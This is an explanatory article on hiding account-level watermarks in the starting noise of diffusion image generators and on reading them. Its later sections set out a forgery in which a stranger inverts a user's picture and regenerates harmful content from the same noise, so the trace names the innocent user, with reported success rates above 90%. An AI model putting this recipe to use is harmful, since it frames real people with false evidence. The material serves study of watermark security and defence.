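# Forged watermarks that frame a user of an image generator

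## How a picture's starting noise can carry a hidden mark

An image watermark is a signal hidden in a picture that people can't see but a special program can read. Companies that run AI image generators use watermarks to recognise their own pictures after they have spread across the web, and lawmakers have begun to require them. In *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) point to the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act and to a Chinese mandate meant to keep AI-generated content traceable. Some watermarks record only which company's model made the picture, while others also record which account requested it, so that the company can find the person behind a faked photograph.

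An account-level mark can also lead to the wrong person. Suppose a user called Bob generates a picture of a lighthouse, which carries his mark, and posts it. A stranger downloads it, estimates the random noise from which the generator built it, and generates a harmful picture from the same noise. The harmful picture then carries Bob's mark too, so the company can read the mark correctly and still trace the picture to Bob, who didn't make it. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) described this attack as well as introducing an account-level mark. It assumed that the stranger had a copy of the company's model, and its trace named Bob.

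### Who is involved, and what they want to know

The operator is the company or person that runs the image generator and holds the secret key used to write and read marks. Users send the generator prompts, short descriptions of the picture they want, and receive pictures. The forger doesn't have the key and wants a picture that carries someone else's mark. The verifier checks pictures for marks. This is often the operator, but *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also allows for an outside service that the operator trusts with the key and that platforms, fact-checkers or regulators can consult. In that paper's setting, the verifier sees only the picture, not the prompt or any record of how the generator made it.

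Older papers use some of these words differently. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023), the "forger" is a user who tries to remove the mark from her own picture, which is nearly the opposite of forging a mark to frame someone else.

Detection checks whether a picture came from the operator's model, while tracing (many papers write "attribution" or "identification") checks whose account it came from. Tracing is harder because the verifier has to tell one user's mark from thousands of similar ones after the picture has been compressed, cropped or blurred. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (Lee and Cho, 2026) compares published marks on both tasks after such damage. The detection test found the ZoDiac mark in 98% of marked pictures when set to misread 1% of unmarked pictures as marked. Tracing with the same mark picked the right key out of 64 only 3% of the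 time, about twice the rate of guessing. Gaussian Shading scored nearly 100% on both tasks.

The simplest form of tracing compares the recovered mark with every key on file and returns the closest match. This method assumes that the picture has a mark, so it returns a name for any picture, even an unmarked one. An operator therefore has to run detection first. Lee and Cho point out that even then, both results are statistical decisions under a chosen key and threshold, and neither proves ownership on its own.

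### From noise to picture

The marks discussed here depend on how a latent diffusion model works. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, and Stable Diffusion made it familiar. The model has an encoder $\mathcal{E}$, which compresses a picture $x$ into a much smaller array of numbers called a latent, $z_0=\mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$, which turns a latent back into a picture. In the versions of Stable Diffusion used in much of the watermark research, a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture holds 786,432 numbers and its latent holds 16,384.

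Between the encoder and the decoder sits a network that estimates noise. In training, engineers take the latent of a real picture and mix it with random numbers $\epsilon$ drawn from the standard bell curve:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to $T$ (practically pure noise), and $\alpha_t$ is a number fixed in advance that falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises. The network takes $z_t$ as input and learns to estimate $\epsilon$, the noise that was mixed in.

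To generate a picture, the model draws an array $z_T$ of random numbers, the initial noise, and removes the noise in steps, often about 50. The decoder then turns the clean latent into a picture. Generation doesn't use the encoder. A separate text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which the network takes in along with the noisy latent at every step. In practice, the model uses a technique called guidance: it computes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

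The procedure for the steps is the sampler. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced a widely used one, DDIM. Write $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ for the network's noise estimate, where $\theta$ stands for the network's trained weights and $c$ for the prompt. A DDIM step first guesses the clean latent, then moves part of the way there:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

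Earlier samplers added a little randomness at each step, but DDIM adds none. If the model, prompt and settings are fixed, the initial noise therefore determines the picture. Song and colleagues also found that pictures generated from the same initial noise kept most of their large-scale features when the number of steps changed.

The operator can hide a mark in the initial noise because a user who asks for a lighthouse does not care which of the many possible lighthouses arrives. For example, it can use the secret key to set which of the 16,384 numbers are positive and which are negative, and draw their sizes at random as usual. If the signs look random to anyone without the key, the array looks like any other random array, and the picture made from it looks like any other generated picture. To read the mark, the operator must then recover the noise from the picture.

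### Running the model backwards

Inversion does this. The verifier encodes the picture to get $z_0$ and then retraces the DDIM steps from the clean end to the noisy one:

$$z_{t+1}\approx\sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\;\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

The symbols are the same as before, except that $\varnothing$, an empty prompt, replaces $c$. After the last step, the verifier has $\hat z_T$, an estimate of the initial noise.

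The $\approx$ is there because undoing a step exactly would require the network's noise estimate at $z_{t+1}$, and $z_{t+1}$ is what the verifier is trying to find. The verifier instead uses the estimate at $z_t$, which it already has. The two estimates are close when the steps are small. When Song and colleagues ran small photographs back to noise and forward again, the average squared error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000.

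The verifier can leave out the prompt, even though it shaped the picture at every step. The finished picture already contains whatever the prompt contributed, and the network can estimate noise without a description because its training blanks out some of the prompts. Including the prompt can actually increase the error. *EDICT* (Wallace, Gokul and Naik, 2022) took 5,000 captioned photographs through the same round trip in 50 steps. With no prompt, the squared error was 0.030, and half of that came from the encoder and decoder alone, which do not undo each other perfectly. With the right caption and full guidance, it was 0.420. The exaggerated difference that guidance adds changes erratically from step to step, so the estimate at $z_t$ no longer closely approximates the one at $z_{t+1}$.

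These errors were measured in rebuilt photographs. Reading a watermark depends on how much of the mark can be recovered, and nearly all of it can be recovered from an unaltered generated picture. When Yang and colleagues tested Gaussian Shading, they inverted pictures with an empty prompt, because people rarely pass on the prompt with the picture. They still recovered more than 99.9% of the mark's bits across a wide range of guidance strengths.

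*FARI* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that changes made to a picture after it is generated damage a watermark far more than the inversion method's own error does. The paper proposes a faster inversion method, and its team includes four of Gaussian Shading's six inventors. As a baseline, they read Gaussian Shading marks with ordinary 50-step DDIM inversion. They recovered every bit from untouched pictures, 98.9% after JPEG compression, 97.5% after cropping and 95.9% after adding visual noise. Wang and colleagues note that inverting with a model other than the one that made the picture also adds error. A mark can tolerate a good deal of error because the verifier only has to distinguish the recovered noise from noise unrelated to the key.

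### Three places to put a mark

Hiding a watermark in a picture's initial noise is a recent technique. The traditional method slightly alters the pixels of the finished picture. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of a system built for internet scale, describes a mark of this kind. One network adds the mark to the generated picture and another reads it, so the same system works with any generator. (Cao and colleagues class SynthID as a mark made during generation, which does not fit that description.) Pixel marks have to be faint to stay invisible, so a strong enough process can erase them. Passing the picture through another diffusion model is often enough.

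An operator can instead build the mark into the decoder. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fix a message and retrain the decoder until every picture it produces contains that message. The retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor, which is little time if a company needs only one message to identify itself. Tracing pictures to accounts requires a separate message, and therefore a separate decoder, for each account. For a million accounts, the retraining would take nearly two years of processor time, and the operator would have to store a million decoders.

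Wen and colleagues were the first to put a mark in the initial noise. They placed a ring-shaped pattern in the noise's frequency spectrum and let the generator run as usual. Nothing alters the picture afterwards, and the mark shows up only as small differences in how the scene is laid out, so many papers call such watermarks "semantic". The operator can give a new user a mark by drawing that user's noise differently, without retraining anything. *SLICE* (2026), which proposes a later scheme of the same family, gives the burden of retraining whenever models, keys or users change as a reason to prefer the noise.

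The other attraction was toughness. Yang and colleagues put six marks from the three families through nine kinds of damage, among them heavy JPEG compression, cropping and blur, with the test set to misread about one unmarked picture in a million. The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 were:

| Mark | Where it sits | Detected, untouched | Detected, after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | finished pixels | 87% | 17% |
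| DwtDctSvd | finished pixels | 100% | 60% |
| RivaGAN | finished pixels | 96% | 71% |
| Stable Signature | decoder | 100% | 50% |
| Tree-Ring | initial noise | 100% | 91% |
| Gaussian Shading | initial noise | 100% | 99.6% |

The inventors of the winning mark ran this test themselves, and other tests give more mixed results. In Lee and Cho's comparison, which used a different mix of damage and a looser threshold, Tree-Ring was detected in only 70% of marked pictures, compared with 82% for Stable Signature. Gaussian Shading was still detected in 100%. A mark that Lee and Cho designed themselves, written into the clean latent just before decoding, reached 99.9%. So the initial noise is a good place for a sturdy mark, but a badly designed mark there can be fragile, and a mark placed elsewhere can also be sturdy.

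Checking a picture for the mark is slow because the verifier must run a large model backwards each time. The operator must also generate pictures with a deterministic sampler such as DDIM. If the sampler adds fresh randomness along the way, inversion no longer recovers the starting noise, and the mark is lost.

### Inversion needs no secret

To read a mark from the initial noise, one first estimates that noise from the picture, a step called inversion, and then uses the secret key to test whether the noise carries a mark and whose it is. Wen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that only parties in control of the model could detect their mark, and the early designs relied on the model being private.

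But the key is needed only to test for the mark. Wang and colleagues write that "inversion needs no secret". Anyone can invert a picture with their own diffusion model, using the same procedure as the verifier. A stranger who inverts Bob's lighthouse picture gets an array of numbers that still contains most of Bob's mark. If the mark is well made, the stranger cannot read it or even tell that it is there, but can still copy it.

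## How the operator reads a user's mark

Gaussian Shading marks Bob's lighthouse picture with a pattern of plus and minus signs in the initial noise, and a stranger can copy that pattern from the picture. The operator builds the pattern from a string of 256 random bits (ones and zeros) that it generated for Bob's account and stored with his name. Every user has a different string. To trace a picture, the operator recovers a string from it and looks for the user whose string matches best.

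### Writing the string into the noise

The initial noise has 16,384 values in 4 layers of 64 by 64, or 64 values for each bit in Bob's string. Yang and colleagues arrange the string as a block of 4 by 8 by 8 bits and fill the array with 64 copies of it, so that most copies of a bit can survive damage to one part of the picture.

The copies would form an obvious repeating pattern, so the operator encrypts them into 16,384 bits that look random to anyone without the secret key. It uses a stream cipher called ChaCha20, which turns a 256-bit key and a 96-bit number called a nonce into a long run of random-looking bits, the keystream. The nonce need not be secret, and changing it produces a new keystream. The operator flips each bit of the repeated string where the keystream has a 1 and leaves it alone where the keystream has a 0. This gives $m_i=r_i\oplus K_i$, where $r_i$ is a bit of the repeated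 string, $K_i$ is the corresponding bit of the keystream and $m_i$ is the encrypted bit.

Each encrypted bit then sets the sign of one noise value, positive for 1 and negative for 0. The size of the value stays random. The operator draws a number $u_i$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$z_i=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{u_i+m_i}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the standard bell curve lies. If $u_i=0.6$, for example, an encrypted 1 gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)=0.84$ and an encrypted 0 gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.3)=-0.52$.

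The generator expects noise from the standard bell curve, and this procedure supplies it. Let $f(z)$ be the height of the curve at $z$. When $m_i=1$, the value follows the positive half of the curve at double height, $2f(z)$, and when $m_i=0$, it follows the negative half at double height. The two cases are equally likely, so on either side of zero

$$p(z)=\tfrac12\cdot 2f(z)=f(z)$$

The encrypted bits are also independent of one another, so the array as a whole has the same distribution as ordinary noise.

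The match is exact only if the keystream consists of true coin tosses. ChaCha20's keystream only resembles them, but nobody knows a feasible way to tell the difference. Yang and colleagues extend this to finished pictures with a proof by contradiction. Suppose an efficient program could tell marked pictures from ordinary ones. Someone could then take any sequence of bits, use it to set the signs, generate a picture and run the program on it. This would distinguish ChaCha20's output from coin tosses, which would break the cipher. So if the cipher is sound, no such program exists.

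That proof covers only one picture per user, as *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Thietke, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the operator reuses the key and nonce, all of Bob's pictures start from the same signs and only the sizes differ. The operator therefore needs a fresh nonce for every picture.

### Recovering the string

To read the mark, the verifier inverts the picture to estimate the noise and keeps only the signs. It converts the signs to bits and flips each bit where the keystream has a 1. This decrypts the bits into 64 copies of the string, with errors. The verifier then decides each of the string's 256 bits by majority vote among the copies.

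The vote removes most of the errors. If inversion and damage reverse 30% of the signs at random, the vote gets about one bit in 2,300 wrong. If they reverse 40%, it gets about 5% of the bits wrong, leaving about 242 of 256 correct. Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing a random share of the signs and generating new pictures from the altered noise. They could read the mark reliably when the share was below 40%. Across their nine kinds of ordinary damage, they recovered an average of 97% of the bits, or about 249.

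A longer string leaves room for fewer copies. With 16 copies of a 1,024-bit string, Yang and colleagues recovered 88% of the bits after damage, but only 73% with 4 copies of a 4,096-bit string.

The verifier also has to know which nonce to use, and Gaussian Shading doesn't put the nonce in the picture. An unencrypted nonce would need many repetitions to survive damage, and those repetitions would reveal the mark. Thietke and colleagues conclude that the operator must store the nonce of every picture it generates and try them all each time it reads a mark. A service that has made a billion pictures would have to produce about two terabytes of keystream to read one mark.

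### How many matching bits are enough

The operator can rarely recover a genuine string perfectly from a damaged picture, so it accepts a partial match. It has to set the threshold for a match high enough that an unmarked picture, such as an ordinary photograph, almost never reaches it by chance.

When the verifier inverts an ordinary photograph, the signs it gets have nothing to do with the keystream. Decrypting them produces random bits, and each recovered bit agrees with Bob's bit with probability one half. The number of agreements $X$ therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 256 coin tosses:

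$$P(X\ge m)=\frac{1}{2^{256}}\sum_{i=m}^{256}\binom{256}{i}$$

Here $\binom{256}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ bits agree. The average is 128 agreements and the standard deviation is 8. (The published voting rule counts a 32–32 tie as a 0, which tilts the recovered bits slightly towards 0. The users' strings are themselves random, so the chance of agreement still averages one half.)

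With more users, an unmarked picture has more chances to match somebody. If $p$ is the chance of reaching the threshold with one user's string, the chance of reaching it with at least one of $N$ strings is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx Np$$

To keep the overall false-positive rate below one in a million with a million users, the operator needs a threshold that a single comparison reaches by luck less than once in a trillion times. The exact sums give these thresholds:

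| Strings compared | Matching bits needed, of 256 | Share | False-positive rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 65.2% | 0.62 in a million |
| 1,000 | 176 | 68.8% | 0.94 in a million |
| 100,000 | 182 | 71.1% | 0.56 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 184 | 71.9% | 0.88 in a million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 191 | 74.6% | 0.73 in a million |

Going from one user to a million raises the threshold by only 17 bits, because each extra bit cuts the chance of an accidental match roughly in half, and by more than half at higher thresholds. Genuine pictures typically match on about 249 bits even after damage, well above all of these thresholds.

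The last row applies to an operator that tries the nonce of every stored picture, which takes at least one comparison per picture rather than one per user. With a billion pictures on file, the operator needs 191 matching bits, even if it has only a million users. The formula in the Gaussian Shading paper uses only the number of users.

The paper also has an off-by-one error that an operator could copy into its own software. Yang and colleagues compute the chance of more than $\tau$ matching bits, but their stated rule accepts pictures with at least $\tau$. For a million users their formula gives $\tau=183$, and accepting pictures with exactly 183 matching bits would raise the false-positive rate to 2.25 in a million. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, use the stricter rule and require more than 181 matching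 bits for 100,000 users, which agrees with the table.

The share of bits that must match also depends on the length of the string. Müller and colleagues calculate that with 100,000 users, a 512-bit string would need to match on only about 65% of its bits, which would make the mark harder to remove but easier to forge. With a million users, a 64-bit string would have to match on 59 bits, or 92%.

Yang and colleagues tested the whole procedure with 1,000 users who each made 10 pictures, and padded the list of users to a million with unused strings. Tracing was almost perfect for seven of the nine kinds of damage. Changes in brightness gave the worst result, with 95.5% of pictures traced to the right user. They also tested 50,000 ordinary photographs and found false-positive rates close to the calculated ones. At a rate of one in a million, 50,000 photographs would produce only 0.05 false matches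 on average, so this test can't directly confirm rates that low, and the operator relies on the coin-toss argument instead.

### What "one in a million" refers to

The false-positive rate is the chance that an unmarked picture matches some user's string by luck. It applies to each picture checked, so a platform that checks a billion unmarked pictures against a million users' strings at the 184-bit threshold should expect about 880 of the pictures to match a user.

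The coin-toss argument works only if the picture's noise is unrelated to the keystream, so it doesn't apply to a picture that someone made to match. A forger who starts from the noise of Bob's lighthouse picture starts with Bob's encrypted signs, so the forged picture should match Bob's string. Even a match that would be very unlikely by luck therefore doesn't rule out forgery.

Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) attach the same condition to their mark in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. They prove that its false-positive rate can't exceed a limit the operator chooses, but only for an image "generated independently of the watermarking key". A picture built on noise from a marked picture fails that condition, even if the forger has never seen the key.

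### Other marks in the initial noise

Tree-Ring can detect a mark but can't identify the user, because the operator writes the same rings into every picture's noise. The verifier inverts the picture to recover the noise, computes the noise's frequency spectrum (a description of the array as a sum of waves) and adds up the squared differences between the values on the rings and the expected values. It converts the total into a p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would match at least this closely, and reports a mark if the p-value is low enough.

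These p-values don't translate directly into error rates. Müller and colleagues measured them on 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked pictures for each of four models. To limit misreadings to one unmarked picture in a thousand, they needed a cutoff of 0.0056 on one model and 0.0005 on another. An operator therefore has to measure the cutoff on its own model, and would need far more than 5,000 unmarked pictures to establish a rate of one in a million. Unlike Gaussian Shading, the rings also change the distribution of the noise.

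The pseudorandom-code (PRC) watermark can identify users without a store of nonces. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some bits have changed. Ordinary codes have a structure that a stranger could notice, but *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced codes whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and proposed using that output in place of a generator's random numbers. Gunn and colleagues did this for images by taking the signs of the initial noise from such a code.

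The secret key contains nearly 16,000 parity checks with the paper's settings. Each check covers three positions in the noise and specifies whether an even or an odd number of them should be negative. In ordinary noise, a check holds half the time. To mark a picture, the operator chooses one of the many sign patterns that satisfy every check, then reverses just under 2% of the signs at random, which helps to hide the structure. About 95% of the checks hold in the finished noise. If damage then reverses 20% of the signs, about 60% still hold, far more than chance could explain.

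The code can also carry a message, such as a user's account number. Gunn and colleagues recovered 512-bit messages from damaged pictures and up to 2,500 bits from undamaged ones, although decoding a message tolerates less damage than detecting the mark. The verifier reads the account number directly, without checking the picture against every user. To limit false positives, the operator includes a few fixed test bits in the message, and the verifier rejects any picture in which they come out wrong. Twenty test bits keep the false-positive rate below one in a million, however many users there are. The operator uses fresh randomness for each picture, so one key works for all of them.

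Yang and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Gaussian Shading++*. Two of the four layers of noise hold a pseudorandom code that encodes a 32-bit seed, and the operator draws a new seed for each picture. The other two hold 32 copies of the user's 256-bit string, encrypted with a keystream made from the seed and a secret key. The seed replaces the nonce and is stored in the picture itself, so the verifier can decode it, rebuild the keystream and decrypt the string.

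The vote is also more refined. In the original scheme every copy counts equally, but a noise value close to zero could easily have changed sign along the way. Gaussian Shading++ therefore weights each copy by

$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\hat z_i}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2(1+\sigma^2)}}\right)$$

where $\hat z_i$ is the recovered noise value and $\sigma$ is the expected size of the recovery error. The function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so values near zero count for little and large ones count almost fully. After decrypting these weighted votes, the verifier adds them up for each bit and takes the sign of the total. It then compares the string with every user's, as in Gaussian Shading, and the same thresholds apply.

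In tests by Yang and colleagues at a false-positive rate of one in a million, the verifier detected the PRC mark in 85% of blurred pictures, Gaussian Shading++ in 97% and the original Gaussian Shading in 100%. The gap between the two newer marks widened with stronger guidance, and at the highest setting tested the verifier detected PRC in 43% of blurred pictures and Gaussian Shading++ in 78%. The seed is the weak point of Gaussian Shading++, because if the verifier decodes it wrongly, the keystream is wrong and the whole string is lost. These decoding errors were common when the team compressed pictures with neural networks.

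Yang and colleagues also describe a version that outsiders can read. Its 256 bits hold a 32-bit account number and a 224-bit digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the operator can produce. A signature fails if even one bit is wrong, so this version is much more fragile. After blurring, the share of pictures traced to the right user fell from 98% to 16%.

### What undetectability guarantees

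A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell it from ordinary randomness. Gunn and colleagues make this precise by imagining a tester who doesn't know whether a generator marks its pictures. She may request as many pictures as she can handle and choose each prompt after seeing the earlier results. The mark is undetectable if, for every tester with realistic computing power,

$$\left|P(\text{answers "marked"}\mid\text{marked})-P(\text{answers "marked"}\mid\text{unmarked})\right|$$

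is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the number of noise values $n$ grows.

The mark therefore can't noticeably harm picture quality or variety, because any computable measure of either would then reveal the mark. Gunn and colleagues also trained an image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. On new pictures, it did no better than guessing for the PRC mark, but it learned to recognise every other mark they tried, including Gaussian Shading with a fixed key. Thietke and colleagues prove that Gaussian Shading meets the same kind of standard if the operator changes the nonce for every picture.

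The guarantee for PRC depends on the unproven but widely used assumption that "learning parity with noise" is hard, as *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) explains. Roughly, this means that nobody can efficiently solve a large system of equations in ones and zeros when some of the given answers are wrong. The proof also needs larger codes than a picture has room for, and Gunn and colleagues advise against using their mark where undetectability is critical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, estimate that an attacker could detect the mark in fewer than $2^{46}$ operations, whereas cryptographers commonly aim to make attacks require $2^{128}$.

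Even a perfectly undetectable mark could be copied. Gunn and colleagues tested one kind of forgery, in which the forger trains a classifier to recognise marked pictures and then adjusts an unmarked picture until the classifier accepts it. They argue that this fails against any undetectable mark because the classifier has nothing to learn from. This argument holds for a forger who must first learn what the mark looks like, but not for one who reuses the noise from one of Bob's pictures.

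## How a harmless picture is turned into false evidence

A forger can frame Bob with one picture that Bob made, a diffusion model and a prompt. The forger keeps the noise behind Bob's picture and changes the prompt, which is why Müller and colleagues call this regeneration forgery "reprompting".

### The forgery in two equations

*CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence, writes the forgery in two lines. Let $x_B$ be Bob's lighthouse picture. Write $\mathrm{Inv}$ for a complete inversion, from clean latent to initial noise, and $\mathrm{Gen}$ for a complete generation, from initial noise to clean latent. The forger first computes

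$$\tilde z_T=\mathrm{Inv}(\mathcal{E}(x_B))$$

This is the same calculation that the verifier runs before testing a picture for a mark. The forger then picks a harmful prompt $c'$ and computes

$$x_F=\mathcal{D}(\mathrm{Gen}(\tilde z_T,\,c'))$$

This is how anyone generates a picture, except that an ordinary user starts from fresh random numbers and the forger starts from $\tilde z_T$.

When someone reports the harmful picture $x_F$ to the operator, the verifier inverts it and gets

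$$\hat z_T=\mathrm{Inv}(\mathcal{E}(x_F))\approx\tilde z_T\approx z_T$$

where $z_T$ is the noise that the operator originally drew for Bob's lighthouse. The first $\approx$ covers the verifier's inversion error and the second covers the forger's. The verifier decrypts the signs of $\hat z_T$, takes the vote and finds Bob's string. Every step of the trace has worked as designed, and it names the wrong person.

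### Why the mark doesn't depend on the prompt

The operator adds the watermark before the image generator uses the prompt. In Gaussian Shading, each noise value depends on an encrypted bit and a random number, not on the prompt.

The operator needs a verifier that can read Bob's mark whatever he asked for, because Bob may ask for a lighthouse today and a bowl of fruit tomorrow, and the verifier receives the pictures without their prompts. The verifier can therefore also read Bob's mark in a picture made from the forger's prompt.

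Because the sampler is deterministic, a forger who had the operator's model and settings and recovered Bob's noise perfectly could produce exactly the picture that the operator's generator would have made if Bob had typed the harmful prompt and drawn that noise. The verifier could not tell the forgery from a picture Bob had made. In practice, the forger's inversion leaves small errors, which some defences look for. Other defences make the mark depend on what the picture shows.

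Gaussian Shading's watermark is spread through the whole picture, so it is hard to remove without changing the picture a great deal. Yang and colleagues credit this robustness to a "profound binding between the watermark and the image semantics". The forgery shows that the binding is weaker than that phrase suggests, because the watermark is tied to the starting noise, and the same noise can produce a completely different scene.

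### How many errors the mark can absorb

A forged picture goes through inversion twice, once by the forger and once by the verifier, while a genuine picture goes through it once. Suppose that the forger's round reverses a share $a$ of the signs and the verifier's round reverses a share $b$, independently. A sign that both rounds reverse is correct again, so the share of wrong signs at the end is

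$$q=a(1-b)+b(1-a)$$

If each round reverses 23% of the signs, for example, about 35% are wrong at the end.

Decryption doesn't make this worse. Let $e_i$ be 1 where the sign is wrong and 0 where it is right. With $m_i$, $K_i$ and $r_i$ standing for the encrypted bit, the keystream bit and the bit of the repeated string, as before,

$$(m_i\oplus e_i)\oplus K_i=r_i\oplus e_i$$

With a stream cipher, each wrong sign produces exactly one wrong bit, so the mark can survive JPEG compression. Many other ciphers scramble a whole block of output when one input bit changes, which would make the mark useless after the first compression. Because the stream cipher tolerates errors, it also decrypts a forger's imperfect copy.

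The vote among the 64 copies of each bit then removes most of the errors. If a share $q$ of the signs is wrong, the errors are independent and ties go the wrong way half the time, the chance of getting a bit wrong is

$$\sum_{j=33}^{64}\binom{64}{j}q^j(1-q)^{64-j}+\frac12\binom{64}{32}q^{32}(1-q)^{32}$$

For $q=0.35$ this comes to 0.7%, so the vote gets more than 99% of the bits right:

| Wrong signs | Bits right after the vote | Expected matches, of 256 |
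|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.96% | 256 |
| 35% | 99.3% | 254 |
| 40% | 95% | 242 |
| 45% | 79% | 202 |
| 50% | 50% | 128 |

An operator with a million users requires 184 matches. On this calculation, the expected number of matches stays above 184 until about 46% of the signs are wrong, which is only slightly better than guessing each sign at random.

The errors aren't quite independent, though. Yang and colleagues read marks with different numbers of copies of each bit after heavy JPEG compression. With 4 copies, they recovered 76.9% of the bits. If the errors were independent, that figure would mean about 31% of the signs were wrong, and 64 copies should have recovered 99.9% of the bits. They recovered 98.7%, leaving more than ten times as many wrong bits as the formula predicts. Errors probably cluster in parts of a picture that invert badly, and some pictures come through compression much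 worse than others.

Clustering would have to be severe to protect Bob. If it made the 64 copies worth only 16 independent votes, with 35% of the signs wrong, the vote would still get 89% of the bits right, or about 227 of 256. The expected number of correct bits falls to the threshold of 184 only when the copies are worth about 4 independent votes.

Operators want the verifier to tolerate some wrong signs because people compress, crop and resize pictures before posting them. A verifier that rejected a mark whenever a third of the signs were wrong would stop more forgeries, but it would also miss the mark in many genuine pictures. The verifier checks only how many signs in the array match, which doesn't show whether compression or a forger caused the errors.

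### The first test, in 2024

The Gaussian Shading paper, which first described this forgery, uses a scenario with an operator called Alice, a law-abiding user called Bob, and a rule-breaking user called Trudy. Most of the paper is about catching Trudy, who damages her own pictures to avoid being traced.

Yang and colleagues flipped a random share of the signs to test how well the mark resists removal, even if Trudy has Alice's own model. They could still read the mark with almost 40% of the signs flipped.

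They then pointed out that the same result has another reading. An attacker could use the same procedure, with a different prompt, on one of Bob's pictures. This corresponds to the point on their graph where they flipped nothing and Alice accurately traces the image to Bob. In their words, this enables the attacker "to successfully frame Bob".

This is a limited test of forgery. Yang and colleagues used one experiment for both purposes, tested only the operator's own model, and gave no separate success rate for pictures made with harmful prompts. The test still establishes the main point, because the mark that survived 40% random flips could easily tolerate the errors of a plain copy.

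The two readings are also hard to reconcile. At high flip rates, the generated pictures changed a lot and the mark became unreadable. Yang and colleagues didn't count this as a failure, because they considered the result a different picture whose content the mark was never meant to protect. A forgery's content is also entirely different from the original's, but the problem there is that the mark is still readable.

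The Gaussian Shading paper lists forgery among the method's limitations, advises operators to keep the model from leaking, and leaves defences to future work.

### The November 2026 comparison

Wang and colleagues tested the forgery on a much larger scale in November 2026, as the baseline for a defence of their own. Their test covered the PRC mark and Gaussian Shading++, but not the original Gaussian Shading.

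The operator in the test generates pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompts for the source pictures, which the forger copies, come from MS-COCO, a collection of short, plain photograph captions, and Stable-Diffusion-Prompts, a collection of the longer, more elaborate requests that users of image generators tend to write. For each source picture, the forger picks a different target prompt from a public collection of prompts for inappropriate images and generates a forgery from the recovered noise.

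Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, each with its own 200 prompts, watermark keys and noise, so each result covers 1,000 forgeries. They set the detectors for both watermarks to mistake at most one unmarked picture in a million for a marked one, so luck can't explain the matches.

In the strongest version of the attack, the forger uses the operator's own model. (Forgers can also succeed with a different model, though less often in this test.) With no defence beyond the marks themselves, the verifier accepted between 92.2% and 96.9% of the forgeries as genuine. The same team also measured how often the verifier accepted genuine pictures after ordinary damage, which makes it possible to put the two side by side:

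| Picture | PRC, captions | PRC, user prompts | Gaussian Shading++, captions | Gaussian Shading++, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, untouched | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Genuine, JPEG | 96.9% | 94.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Genuine, blurred | 91.0% | 84.1% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Genuine, neural compression | 88.7% | 85.9% | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| Forged | 95.6% | 92.2% | 96.9% | 94.7% |

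The forgeries' acceptance rates varied by only about one percentage point between seeds. With the PRC mark, the verifier accepted forgeries more often than blurred copies of Bob's real pictures. With Gaussian Shading++, it accepted forgeries slightly less often than JPEG-compressed originals and slightly more often than originals compressed by a neural network. An operator that tightened the test enough to reject most forgeries would therefore probably reject many genuine pictures too.

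These results fit the error calculation. Wang and colleagues estimated the share of wrong signs in genuine pictures, both clean and damaged, and found that the two marks could no longer be decoded when it reached about 36% to 39%. That limit is lower than the theoretical one for the 64-copy vote. Most of the forgeries evidently stayed below it, even after two rounds of inversion.

The test measures whether the verifier accepts a picture, but identifying a user takes a further step. Each mark carried a 32-bit serial number for the picture. A forgery has the same serial number as the picture it was copied from, so an operator that looked the number up in its records would find Bob's account. If the mark had also contained an account number, the forgery would have that too.

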